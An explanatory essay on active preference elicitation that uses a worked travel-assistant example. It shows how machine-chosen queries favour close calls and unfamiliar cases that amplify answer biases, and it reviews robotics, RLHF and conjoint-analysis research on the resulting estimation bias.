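# How machine-selected feedback queries distort the human judgments they elicit

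## How a learner asks people questions, and what counts as a faithful answer

Active preference elicitation finds out what a person wants by asking questions that an algorithm chooses based on earlier answers. Engineers use it to teach robots, psychologists and ethicists use it to study moral judgments such as who should get a donated kidney, and *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) applies it to airline passengers. The method is appealing because people tire of questions, and one well-chosen question can replace several. But the questions an algorithm scores highest tend to be close calls or situations nobody has encountered, and people's answers to those may not reflect their preferences.

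A travel assistant has to learn how someone trades price against journey time. It asks whether they prefer flight A, which costs $300 and takes five hours, or flight B, which costs $220 and takes nine. Each question a learner asks a person is called a query. Choosing A means paying $80 more to save four hours, so a traveller who values an hour at more than $20 should choose A.

To learn from the traveller's answer, the assistant needs a preference model, which is a formula for her preferences with some unknown numbers. Here it could be u = −(price + v × hours)/20, where u is how much she values a flight and v is what an hour is worth to her in dollars. Dividing by 20 sets how sharply she tells flights apart. Suppose the assistant starts with $10, $20 and $30 as equally likely values of v, and she picks A. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a traveller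 with that value would have picked A, then rescales the results to sum to one. Under the response model described below, those chances are 12%, 50% and 88%, and the updated probabilities are 8%, 33% and 59%.

The assistant then asks again, with the four hours now costing $100 instead of $80. It puts the chance of A at 52%, so it can't predict her answer and will learn something from either reply. But if her true figure is $25 an hour, she values the two options equally. A query whose options the person values almost equally is a near-tie.

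Working systems follow the same loop of asking, updating and asking again. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, and trained software on their answers. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair and judged hundreds or thousands of pairs. In *Value of Information* (2026), a language model helping someone choose a flight writes its own multiple-choice question about one aspect of that person's preferences.

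### Where the questions come from

The assistant could draw pairs of flights at random from the timetable, but many pairs would teach it nothing because nearly everyone would pick the flight that is both cheaper and faster. It could instead search a set of real flights for the most useful pair. It could also make up flights with any price and duration, even if no airline sells such a ticket. Making up the situation in this way is called query synthesis. The learner's selection rule is the score it maximises when it picks or builds a query.

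*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) shows that a model can learn more from the same number of labels when it chooses which data points people label. On an artificial classification problem with 400 data points, a model trained on 30 randomly chosen points was right 70% of the time, while one trained on 30 points it chose itself was right 90% of the time. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% when the model chose. The labels in both tasks have right answers, however. Whether a post is about hockey doesn't depend on who reads it or the order in which posts arrive, but preferences may depend on such things.

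Settles also describes an early problem with synthesised queries. In 1992, Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters for a neural network that generated its own queries, and many of the images were meaningless hybrids of characters. Choosing queries from real cases avoids this, which is a large part of why researchers moved to it. Synthesis has since come back, partly for speed. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) compute the best pair directly instead of scoring every pair in a stock, and where only real items can be used, they look for a suitable real pair to replace the invented one. In robotics, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also covers synthesised comparisons, and describes the practical nuisance that the person has to wait for each new query because it depends on all the earlier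 answers.

Building questions from real cases doesn't make them typical. Two flights may both exist even though no traveller ever has to choose between them, and a learner that searches for useful pairs will select odd ones more often than a timetable would produce them. The distribution that ultimately matters is the deployment distribution, meaning the situations in which the assistant will use what it has learned and how often each occurs. Random draws from that distribution resemble it by construction, while selected or invented queries generally don't.

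### The response model

The chances of 12%, 50% and 88% came from a response model, which is the learner's assumed probability of each answer given the person's preferences and the query. The standard one is logistic:

P(choose A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If she values the flights equally, the formula gives 50%. A difference of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings representing the chance that one beats the other.

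Only u(A) and u(B) appear on the right-hand side, which is a strong assumption. It means that u stays the same from one query to the next and that the answer depends only on the two options, not on which flight comes first, how the screen describes it, or what the assistant asked a minute ago. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) explicitly makes a version of this assumption, that answers are conditionally independent given the reward function. This means that once you know what she wants, her seventh answer doesn't help you predict her eighth. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) list stability and indifference to the sequence of queries among the assumptions of active learning, and they doubt that moral preferences have either property.

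The formula also can't distinguish a traveller who cares little about an hour from one who cares a good deal but answers carelessly. It uses only how consistently someone chooses, and both travellers choose each option close to half the time.

Researchers have modified the formula in several ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, and they let raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or too unlike to compare, so their model favours pairs a moderate distance apart. These changes adjust the assumed error rate, but none of them accounts for errors that consistently lean one way, such as a habit of choosing whichever option comes first.

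### Three tests of an answer

A faithful answer, as the term is used here, survives irrelevant changes of wording, order and occasion, and agrees with what the person chooses or endorses in the real situation. That breaks down into three tests:

1. She gives the same answer when the assistant presents the same facts in an equivalent way.
2. She gives the same answer on another day.
3. Her answer matches what she does, or on reflection stands by, when the choice is real.

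Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list much the same signs of a genuine preference in *Position*, a paper on the ratings companies use to train chatbots. They add that the preference should fit with the person's related attitudes.

No single test is enough to show that an answer is faithful. A traveller who just wants the questions to stop can pick the cheaper flight every time. Her answer will stay the same if the learner swaps the order of the options, rewords the query or asks again on another day, even though she books the fast flight whenever she travels. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a more innocent case, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent and report real preferences, but they are judging different things.

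Repeating a question on another day doesn't reliably show whether the answer is faithful. If the screen is the same both times, whatever influenced the first answer will also influence the second. A changed answer isn't necessarily an error either, since people change their minds.

Agreement with real choices might be a sufficient test for answers about flights, but many moral queries have no real choice to compare with, since very few people ever decide who gets a kidney. Real choices can also depend on how the options are presented (a booking site has to list its flights in some order), and people regret some of what they buy. That is why the third test includes the words "stands by".

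### Whether there is a preference before the question

All three tests treat the preference as existing before the question is asked. Psychologists have disputed this for decades. The evidence Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* favours the view that people often hold constructed preferences, which they form as they answer, from whatever considerations are salient at the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. Yet when they had to name a selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets the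 same way, but for these gamblers they gave opposite rankings.

Economists tried hard to eliminate this pattern, and some eventually did, in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have learned to be consistent under pressure. Either way, an ordinary preference query provides neither the feedback nor the penalties. Slovic's claim that people make up preferences on the spot is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who flies every month probably has a settled view about four hours and $80.

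Political scientists have argued about a bleaker possibility, that many people have no opinion to report. Philip Converse interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found their answers on several issues so weakly related over time that he concluded many of them had none. Answers given without an opinion are called non-attitudes. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how vague the questions were and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to that vagueness. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued, much as Slovic did, that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. A recent Harvard paper, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, examines both Converse's explanation and the one based on flawed questions. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still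 cannot cut 23% flip rate*, it finds both inadequate.

A learner needs to treat stable preferences, constructed preferences and non-attitudes differently. If a person's preference is stable, more queries bring the estimate closer to it. If she constructs it when asked, her answer is informative only about what she prefers in that context. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. If someone has a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn, but the logistic formula will still fit a number to their answers.

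Telling non-attitudes from constructed preferences takes some judgment. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they count as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, which they call a constructed preference because the reply could pass for balanced or evasive. They relied on their reading of the content to separate the two cases, since the scores alone wouldn't have been enough.

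### Three ways to end up with the wrong preferences

Suppose the assistant finishes its questions and gets the traveller wrong. Three quite different things could have happened.

She may have made random errors by tapping the wrong flight, losing concentration, or weighing things a little differently each time. These errors have no preferred direction, so they tend to cancel out as answers accumulate, provided the response model allows for roughly the right amount of them.

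Or the query itself may have distorted her answers. Suppose the app always lists the faster flight first, and she leans towards whichever flight comes first by half a unit of u. If the flights are otherwise tied, she picks the faster one 62% of the time instead of 50%, but if she already favours it by three units, the lean only moves her from 95% to 97%. So the lean mainly affects close calls. Half a unit is worth $10, so when the faster flight always saves four hours, the assistant will settle on a value of time $2.50 an hour too high, however many pairs it shows her.

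A similar lean appears even when people have themselves judged two options equal. In a 1975 study that Slovic recounts, participants adjusted pairs of options until they considered the two equal, and in a later session chose between them. The logistic formula predicts that they would choose each option about half the time. Instead, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average rather than the one with more home runs. In a later problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, but when others filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied that choice. Slovic does not treat either choosing or matching as the accurate measure, and warns against assuming that choice shows the "true" preference.

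Finally, the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion even when every answer is honest. Suppose the fast flights all leave at six in the morning, and she turns them down because she wants to sleep. The preference model omits departure times, so the assistant infers that she hardly minds long journeys. Her answers would pass all three tests of faithfulness, but the estimate would be wrong for any fast flight that leaves at noon. Keswani and colleagues call this model misspecification and simulate it with artificial respondents that use information missing from the learner's model, or that decide by if-then rules when the model assumes a weighted sum.

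You can't tell from poor predictions alone which of these has happened. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a flight assistant that updates by Bayes' rule much as above, but learns by watching choices instead of picking its own questions. With simulated travellers, its accuracy approached 80% after five rounds. It did substantially worse with 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose from five different sets of three flights. The researchers attribute the drop to choices that didn't always match the stated preferences. Those mismatches could be slips, effects of how the flights were displayed, or sensible choices that a description of four separate features can't express. Telling these apart would have required repeated sets, reordered sets and a richer preference model.

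## What selection rules look for, and why they favour close calls and strange cases

A learner's selection rule determines which questions people see, and most of the common rules favour close calls, strange cases, or both.

### Answers the learner can't predict

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the query whose answer the learner is least able to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, in bits. If the learner gives option A a probability p, then

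H(answer | query) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 bits when p is 95%, and 0 when the learner is certain. So with two options, the rule picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*, a comparison of selection rules for language-model training.

But a prediction of 50% can come about in two ways. Suppose the travel assistant has two equally likely hypotheses about the traveller, and two pairs of flights it could show her. With the first pair, she is indifferent under both hypotheses, so she picks flight A half the time. With the second, she picks flight A with probability 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.05 under the other. The assistant predicts 50% for both pairs, so both score 1 bit, but only her answer to the second would help it work out which hypothesis is true.

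Volume removal, once a popular rule in robotics, has the same blind spot. The learner's belief is a cloud of possible preferences, each with some weight, and an answer takes weight away from the preferences that made it improbable. The rule picks the query that removes the most weight. To be safe whichever answer comes back, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, maximise the smaller of the two possible removals:

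min{ E[1 − P(A | preferences, query)], E[1 − P(B | preferences, query)] }

Here E is the average over the learner's current belief. The two terms add up to one, so the score is at most one half, which it reaches whenever the learner predicts 50%. Both pairs of flights again get the maximum score.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with two identical options maximises volume removal. They argue that the rule worked in practice only because optimisers usually got stuck on some other query before finding that one. Even when the options differ, they may not differ enough for anyone to notice. In one of their examples, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The rule splits the range in half and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because a perfectly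 accurate answer would rule out half the speeds. But a real person can't see the difference between those two speeds.

### Information gain

The replacement that Bıyık and colleagues proposed subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner had the person's preferences exactly right:

information gain = H(answer | query) − E[H(answer | preferences, query)]

The first term measures how unsure the learner is of the person's answer, and the second measures how undecided the person is likely to be. For the pair on which the traveller is indifferent under both hypotheses, each term is 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the other pair, the first term is still 1 bit, but her answer has an entropy of only 0.29 bits under either hypothesis, so the gain is about 0.71 bits. Two identical flights also score 0, the lowest possible score.

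In simulations of four robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers than under volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain to neural-network preference models. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the advantage of information gain grew when the simulated answers were noisier, because it separates uncertainty about the preferences from noise in the answers.

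Choosing questions by expected information gain largely avoids close calls early in learning, but stops doing so as the estimate narrows. Suppose the assistant has established that an hour is worth either $24 or $26 to the traveller, with equal probability, and can offer to save her four hours at any price. At $100, she takes the faster flight 45% of the time if an hour is worth $24 and 55% of the time if it is worth $26, and the expected gain is 0.007 bits. At $160, she nearly always refuses in both cases, and the expected gain is 0.001 bits. No available question is very informative by this stage, but the close call yields more than five times as much information as the easy one.

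The general pattern shows up in a formula that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of language-model training, gives for the information in one comparison:

information = p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

Δφ lists the differences between the two options, feature by feature (for flights, the differences in price and in hours). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the person is indifferent and about 0.05 when she picks one option 95% of the time. The other factor grows with the square of the differences. A learner that maximises this product looks for two options that differ widely on every feature but appeal to her about equally. The formula therefore favours real dilemmas over choices that are close only because the options are almost the same, such as 4.9 versus 5.1 metres per second. If the assistant asks her to trade $200 against eight hours instead of $100 against four,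 the gain rises from 0.007 bits to 0.028.

The formula does not limit the time saved to eight hours. A choice in which $1,500 saves 60 hours would yield 0.72 bits, because at that scale the $24 and $26 hypotheses predict opposite answers with 95% confidence. But the slower flight would have to take two and a half days longer. A learner restricted to the timetable asks about near-ties, while one that can invent flights avoids them, at least according to its own response model, by asking about a trade that no traveller has had to consider. It is unknown whether her value of time would be the same at that scale.

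### Why close calls magnify small influences

The traveller's half-unit lean towards whichever flight comes first changes about twelve answers in a hundred when she otherwise likes both flights equally, but only about two in a hundred when she would pick the first one 95% of the time anyway.

The reason is that the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), the same factor that appears in the information formula. So for options a given distance apart, the most informative queries are also the ones where an irrelevant influence changes the most answers. No rule based only on p can avoid this, because an answer that is sensitive to small differences in what the traveller wants is just as sensitive to anything else that adds to u, such as the order of the flights or a question she has just answered.

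Information gain does not protect against this, because its second term counts only the indecision that the response model predicts, and the standard model does not account for bias in people's answers. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as their model of the person.

More changed answers don't necessarily mean a worse estimate. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 95% to 97% also corresponds to half a unit, so a lean that applied equally to every query would distort the estimated difference by the same amount at either point. But at a near-tie, the lean can reverse which option appears better. If she prefers the slower flight by 0.2 units and the app always lists the faster one first, she will pick the faster one 57% of the time. Repeating the query only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

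### How a learner invents strange cases

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, an early system that makes up its queries from scratch. It first collects random behaviour in a training environment and fits a model, p(trajectory), of how probable any sequence of situations and actions is. Then it composes new trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, the system composes more trajectories, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. An agent acts on what the networks have learned only after this process ends, so a person can label a crash unsafe without a crash having to happen.

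ReQueST uses four selection rules and composes a separate trajectory for each:

- Maximise uncertainty. The system looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree, measured by how far each one's prediction lies from their average. For a single step this works out to the information-gain formula, with the networks as equally likely hypotheses.
- Maximise predicted reward, which is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps. This exposes behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as excellent, and that an agent would go on to exploit.
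- Minimise predicted reward. Disasters are rare in ordinary data, so the system composes some and lets the person confirm that they are bad.
- Maximise novelty, meaning the average distance from everything the person has already labelled, whatever its predicted reward.

A realism term then tempers each of the four scores. If J is the score, the system asks about the trajectory that maximises

J(trajectory) + λ log p(trajectory)

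The constant λ sets the penalty for improbable trajectories. Reddy and colleagues warn that with λ = 0 the queries can be "incomprehensible to the user" and unlike anything the agent will meet later. A very high λ keeps the system from reaching the hypothetical cases it would learn most from.

The trolley problem shows why a selection rule can favour a moral dilemma. A train conductor can let the train run on and harm several people, or divert it and harm one. If every case in the training data has either an empty track or fewer people on the current track than on the other, a consequentialist, who wants the least harm, and a deontologist, who refuses to harm anyone by his own act, will give the same labels. The informative query has more people on the current track and at least one on the other, because the consequentialist would then divert the train and the deontologist would not.

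If the consequentialist and the deontologist each answer with 95% confidence, this is the pair worth 0.71 bits. But somebody who finds both principles compelling may consider the choice nearly a tie. A learner that allows only for a firm consequentialist or a firm deontologist cannot represent her, so it will treat her hesitant answer as strong evidence for one or the other.

The experiments used simulated users, programs that labelled behaviour correctly. In a navigation task, the agent trained from one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap it had never been near. ReQueST could request labels for any position, including the trap, and its agent never fell in. Systems that could request labels only for behaviour in the training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

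Reddy and colleagues also varied λ, and the best setting depended on the task. Navigation needed λ = 0, but they had designed that task as a check in which unrealistic queries should do best. An intermediate value worked best when the system trained on handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and was tested on 0 to 4. The strictest realism worked best in a car-racing game, where the training and test situations were alike. Even then, the optimised trajectories were incomprehensible until the researchers also started each one from a real scene and constrained how one scene could follow another.

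Strange queries help when deployment will differ from the data the learner started with. In navigation and digit tests without such a difference, ReQueST did no better than systems that asked about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The simulated user doesn't hesitate over an odd scene or make up an opinion on the spot, so the results show how much strange queries help a learner that gets correct answers, but not whether people can give those answers.

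### Closeness and unfamiliarity

Machine-selected queries can distort answers in two separate ways. First, the person may value the options almost equally. She may have a real preference between two flights, but if it is small, the order on the screen can outweigh it. Second, the situation may be outside her experience. She may then have no preference until the question makes her construct one, or she may picture the situation differently from the learner's description.

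A choice can be close without being strange, and the reverse is also possible. A regular customer choosing between two favourite lunches faces a close but familiar choice. When ReQueST minimised predicted reward in the racing game, it showed a car leaving the road as fast as it could, which few people have watched but anyone could easily label. The trolley problem can be both close and unfamiliar, which makes it risky to learn from, even if it scores as highly informative under the formula.

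| Selection rule | Close calls | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Yes, more and more as the estimate improves | Mainly when it can invent queries |
| Volume removal | Yes, even identical options | Mainly when it can invent queries |
| Information gain | Few at first, many once the estimate is narrow | Yes, when it can invent queries or stretch the stakes |
| Novelty seeking | Only by accident | Yes, compared with earlier queries |
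| Maximising predicted reward | Yes, if both options in a pair score highly | Yes, where the predictions are wrong |
| Minimising predicted reward | Rarely, for a single behaviour | Yes, mostly disasters |

The entries for closeness depend on how far training has progressed, because a learner can only estimate which choices are close for the person. Early on, it may give each option a 50% probability when she finds the choice obvious. Reddy and colleagues treat it as a useful sign when the queries that maximise the learner's uncertainty also look ambiguous to the person, because the learner's estimates then probably match her judgments.

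Novelty is relative in a similar way. In the racing game, the query that maximised novelty showed a stationary car, which is ordinary to people but was rare in the earlier data. With λ = 0, the same rule selected the white void beyond the edge of the map, which is strange to people too.

### Rules for comparing language-model responses

Developers train language models on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and most of the rules for choosing those comparisons are closely related. The 2026 survey lists posterior variance (the learner's uncertainty about the difference in reward), predictive entropy, expected information gain, and designs that pick a whole batch of comparisons at once. Researchers disagree about whether near-ties are worth asking about.

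Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that they are the most informative pairs of all. Their aim is to get the preferred response right for every pair in a collection, so a pair is finished once the confidence interval for its difference in reward no longer includes zero. Their practical rule picks the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

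Older designs choose questions by width alone, so they waste some on pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun compare the two approaches on d unrelated pairs, where every difference is 1 except for one small difference ε. A width-based rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-based rule needs 1,000 answers and theirs needs 110. But about 100 of those 110 go to the single near-tie, where a bias in the answers of more than 0.1 in the wrong direction would reverse the result.

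Shen and colleagues recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward. They note that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. They tested eight rules with three language models on two datasets. The best two were versions of D-optimality, which adds up the information formula over a batch of pairs and chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of the total. This favours pairs whose answers are uncertain, but also spreads the comparisons over many kinds of difference.

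The opposite advice is to compare responses that the learner already expects to differ a lot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this maximum difference sampling and notes that it assumes such pairs give more reliable labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested two such rules. One draws a plausible score for each response and pairs a top scorer with a bottom one. The other picks the pair with the largest gap on an optimistic estimate. Training on the resulting data raised the average benchmark score, which started at 0.506, by 0.127 and 0.120 respectively. Random pairs raised it by 0.046, and the rule that purely maximised uncertainty raised it by 0.016. A rule that searched for the best responses raised it by only 0.023, because it kept comparing two strong answers.

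These figures measure how useful the pairs are for training a model, not how well they reveal what somebody prefers. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict preferences, maximising uncertainty did about as well as random choice, though the optimistic rule still did better. Their labels came from a language model that scored each response on its own, so the order of the two responses couldn't affect the result. People's errors on close pairs might strengthen the case for large gaps, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

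Published training recipes already use large gaps. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired responses from a small and a large model of the same family and treated the large model's response as the better one, without using a judge.

Selecting pairs by rule may not be worth the effort in every setting. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that selected the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then took the pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward. Compared with random selection, the rule did little or nothing to increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did stop one fragile model from losing general ability during training. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied the labels. The results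 may differ from those of *ActiveUltraFeedback* because Oh and colleagues drew all their responses from the model in training, while Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models, which leaves much larger gaps in quality for a rule to find.

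## Theory and simulation: when adaptive questioning biases the estimate

Choosing questions based on earlier answers can bias a learner's estimate even if the questions don't affect the person answering them. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed this for adaptive conjoint analysis, a market-research method that estimates how much people value each feature of a product. The respondent sees two versions of the product and says on a numerical scale which one she prefers and by how much. The software picks pairs that it predicts she will like about equally. Firms had used the method for more than 25 years by then.

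### Two questions about two features

Suppose the traveller values a checked bag at $30 and extra legroom at $20. The travel assistant first asks how much more the bag is worth to her than the legroom. The right answer is $10, but her answer is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. She therefore says either $30 or −$10, and her answers are correct on average.

The assistant now has to ask about one feature on its own, and can then work out the other from the first answer. If it follows a rule that selects near-ties, it asks about whichever feature seems to be worth less, because that feature's value is closer to zero. For simplicity, we assume her second answer is exactly right.

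| First answer | Second question | Estimate for bag | Estimate for legroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Legroom | $50 | $20 |
| −$10 | Bag | $30 | $40 |
| Average | | $40 | $30 |
| True value | | $30 | $20 |

Both estimates are $10 too high on average, although neither of her answers is biased. If the assistant had decided in advance to ask about the bag second, it would have estimated legroom at $0 or $40, which averages to the correct $20. But when an error makes one feature look better, the assistant always checks the other one next and leaves the inflated value uncorrected.

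*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* gives the general result. Let w₁ be the larger value, w₂ the smaller, e the error in the first answer and f(e) its probability density. Then

bias in w₁ = ∫ e f(e) de, over errors above w₂ − w₁

bias in w₂ = −∫ e f(e) de, over errors below w₂ − w₁

Since e averages zero, the two biases are equal. They are positive whenever an error can be large enough to reverse the order of the two features. The same bias is a larger proportion of a smaller value, so in the example the estimate for legroom is 50% too high and the estimate for the bag is 33% too high.

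### The winner's curse

The same thing happens with many features. A learner that picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference will sometimes pick one that only looks close because of errors in earlier answers. The true difference therefore tends to be larger than predicted, and the learner revises its estimates upwards. Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after the finding that the highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated the item's value.

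In one simulation, 1,000 respondents valued ten features of a laptop bag at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each answered 20 questions, with random errors that averaged zero. The estimate for the least valued feature was 11.8, which is 18% too high, and the estimate for the most valued was 111.6, about 12% too high.

The inflation distorts estimates of what people would pay because it is uneven. One of the ten "features" was a $30 saving in price, which had a true value of 20 but an estimated value of 23.6. The method overstated the value of money proportionally more than the value of most other features, so it understated what people would pay for those features. Respondents would have paid $150 for the most valuable feature, but the estimate was $142. A firm relying on that estimate would have wrongly left the feature out if adding it cost $145.

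Hauser and Toubia then checked that the winner's curse caused the bias. In a simulation with randomly drawn feature values, the overall bias fell from 4.21 to 0.11 when they stopped favouring near-ties. It also disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, so the bias came from the link between each question and the errors that had led to it. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions, then levelled off. They point out that an analyst who saw the estimates climb in this way might think the respondents' preferences were changing.

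### The field data

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed an experiment with real respondents and laptop bag features. Respondents were randomly assigned, with 88 answering a fixed set of questions and 80 answering questions that the software adapted to them. The weights from the adaptive questions were 42% larger on average. A handle appeared to be worth $15.54 with fixed questions and $27.91 with adaptive ones, which would matter to a firm planning to charge $20 for it.

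This gap is much bigger than the 12–18% bias they found in simulations. Some of the excess may be chance, since the two groups contained different people, and a few weights were smaller with adaptive questions. But the adaptive questions may also have changed how people answered. Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991 that respondents try to use the whole of a numerical scale, which would exaggerate the differences between options that are nearly tied. Response errors were also 16% larger with adaptive questions, despite a popular theory that hard questions make people think more carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody knows the respondents' true values.

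Hauser and Toubia consider the effects modest in most cases. They are about as large as ordinary response error and would change only decisions that depend on fairly exact weights. The bias may also be limited to questions that ask "by how much". When Hauser and Toubia simulated an adaptive method that asks people only to choose, as preference learners usually do, its errors did not differ significantly from those of fixed questions.

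Pooling answers from different people creates another bias, even if nobody makes an error. Suppose travellers' values for a bag and for legroom are each spread evenly between $10 and $50. If the assistant asks each traveller only about the feature she values less, the answers about bags will come only from travellers who value a bag less than legroom, and will average about $23 instead of the $30 average for all travellers. In a simulation with ten features, this kind of selection lowered the pooled weights by 41%.

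### The likelihood reply

In *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied that an analyst who uses the full likelihood can ignore how the software selected its questions. The likelihood is the probability of everything the analyst observed, treated as a function of the unknown preferences. According to the likelihood principle, it contains all the information in the data about those preferences.

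Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, wrote out the argument for choice questions. With a first query x₁ that doesn't depend on the person's preferences, and two more that do depend on her answers, the likelihood is

P(a₁ | preferences, x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | preferences, x₂) × Q(x₃ | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂) × P(a₃ | preferences, x₃)

The a's are her answers, and Q is the probability that the selection rule picks a particular query given the earlier queries and answers. The rule uses only that history, so Q is the same whatever her preferences are. It multiplies the probability of every candidate preference equally and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the results to sum to one. This leaves the formula the analyst would use if all the questions had been fixed in advance.

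The argument holds only if the analyst keeps all the data. Danaf and colleagues attribute the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation to software that used respondents' initial ratings of each feature to choose the pairs, while the estimates left those ratings out. To show how much such an omission can matter, they simulated 10,000 customers choosing between monthly transport plans, first from two random menus and then from menus adapted to their earlier choices. The customers valued access to public transport at $100 a month on average. The estimate was $96 using the first three menus, but $191 using the third menu alone. The error shrank as more menus were added, and after 14 adapted menus the estimate was $100 even without the two random ones.

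Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the bag-and-legroom calculation uses both answers and is still $10 out. Danaf and colleagues establish that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as data accumulate, but it can still be biased in a small sample. If a Bayesian assistant's response model is right and its starting beliefs match the population of travellers, it has a stronger guarantee. Among all the travellers it estimates value legroom at $40, the true average will be $40, regardless of how it chose its questions. The estimate for someone with unusual tastes may still be wrong on average, but the same is true with fixed questions.

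So the reply largely works against the winner's curse, at least for learners that keep every answer and update by Bayes' rule. But it assumes that the response model is correct.

### When answers depend on earlier questions

Each answer in the likelihood above has a probability of the form P(answer | preferences, query). If people's answers also depend on what the learner has already asked, the correct term is

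P(answer | preferences, query, history)

where the history contains all the earlier queries and answers. The selection rule still cancels, but a learner that omits the history has the wrong likelihood, however carefully it fits the data.

Suppose a traveller values an hour at $25, so she is indifferent between paying $100 to save four hours and taking the slower flight. Suppose also that a price seems high to her when the previous question mentioned a lower one, which shifts her half a unit of u towards the slower flight, and that a higher previous price shifts her half a unit the other way. If an assistant starts with a low price and raises it until she begins to refuse, the previous price is always lower. She then accepts $100 only 38% of the time and is evenly split at $90, which gives an estimate of $22.50 an hour. Starting high and working down would give $27.50. If the prices were spread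 evenly around $100 and asked in random order, the shifts would roughly cancel and the estimate would be close to $25.

The assistant could add the shift to its response model but might not be able to estimate it. If every question is about saving four hours and every price is higher than the last, "$25 an hour with a shift" and "$22.50 an hour without one" predict the same answers to every question after the first. To tell them apart, the assistant has to follow some prices with lower ones, even if its selection rule would not choose those questions.

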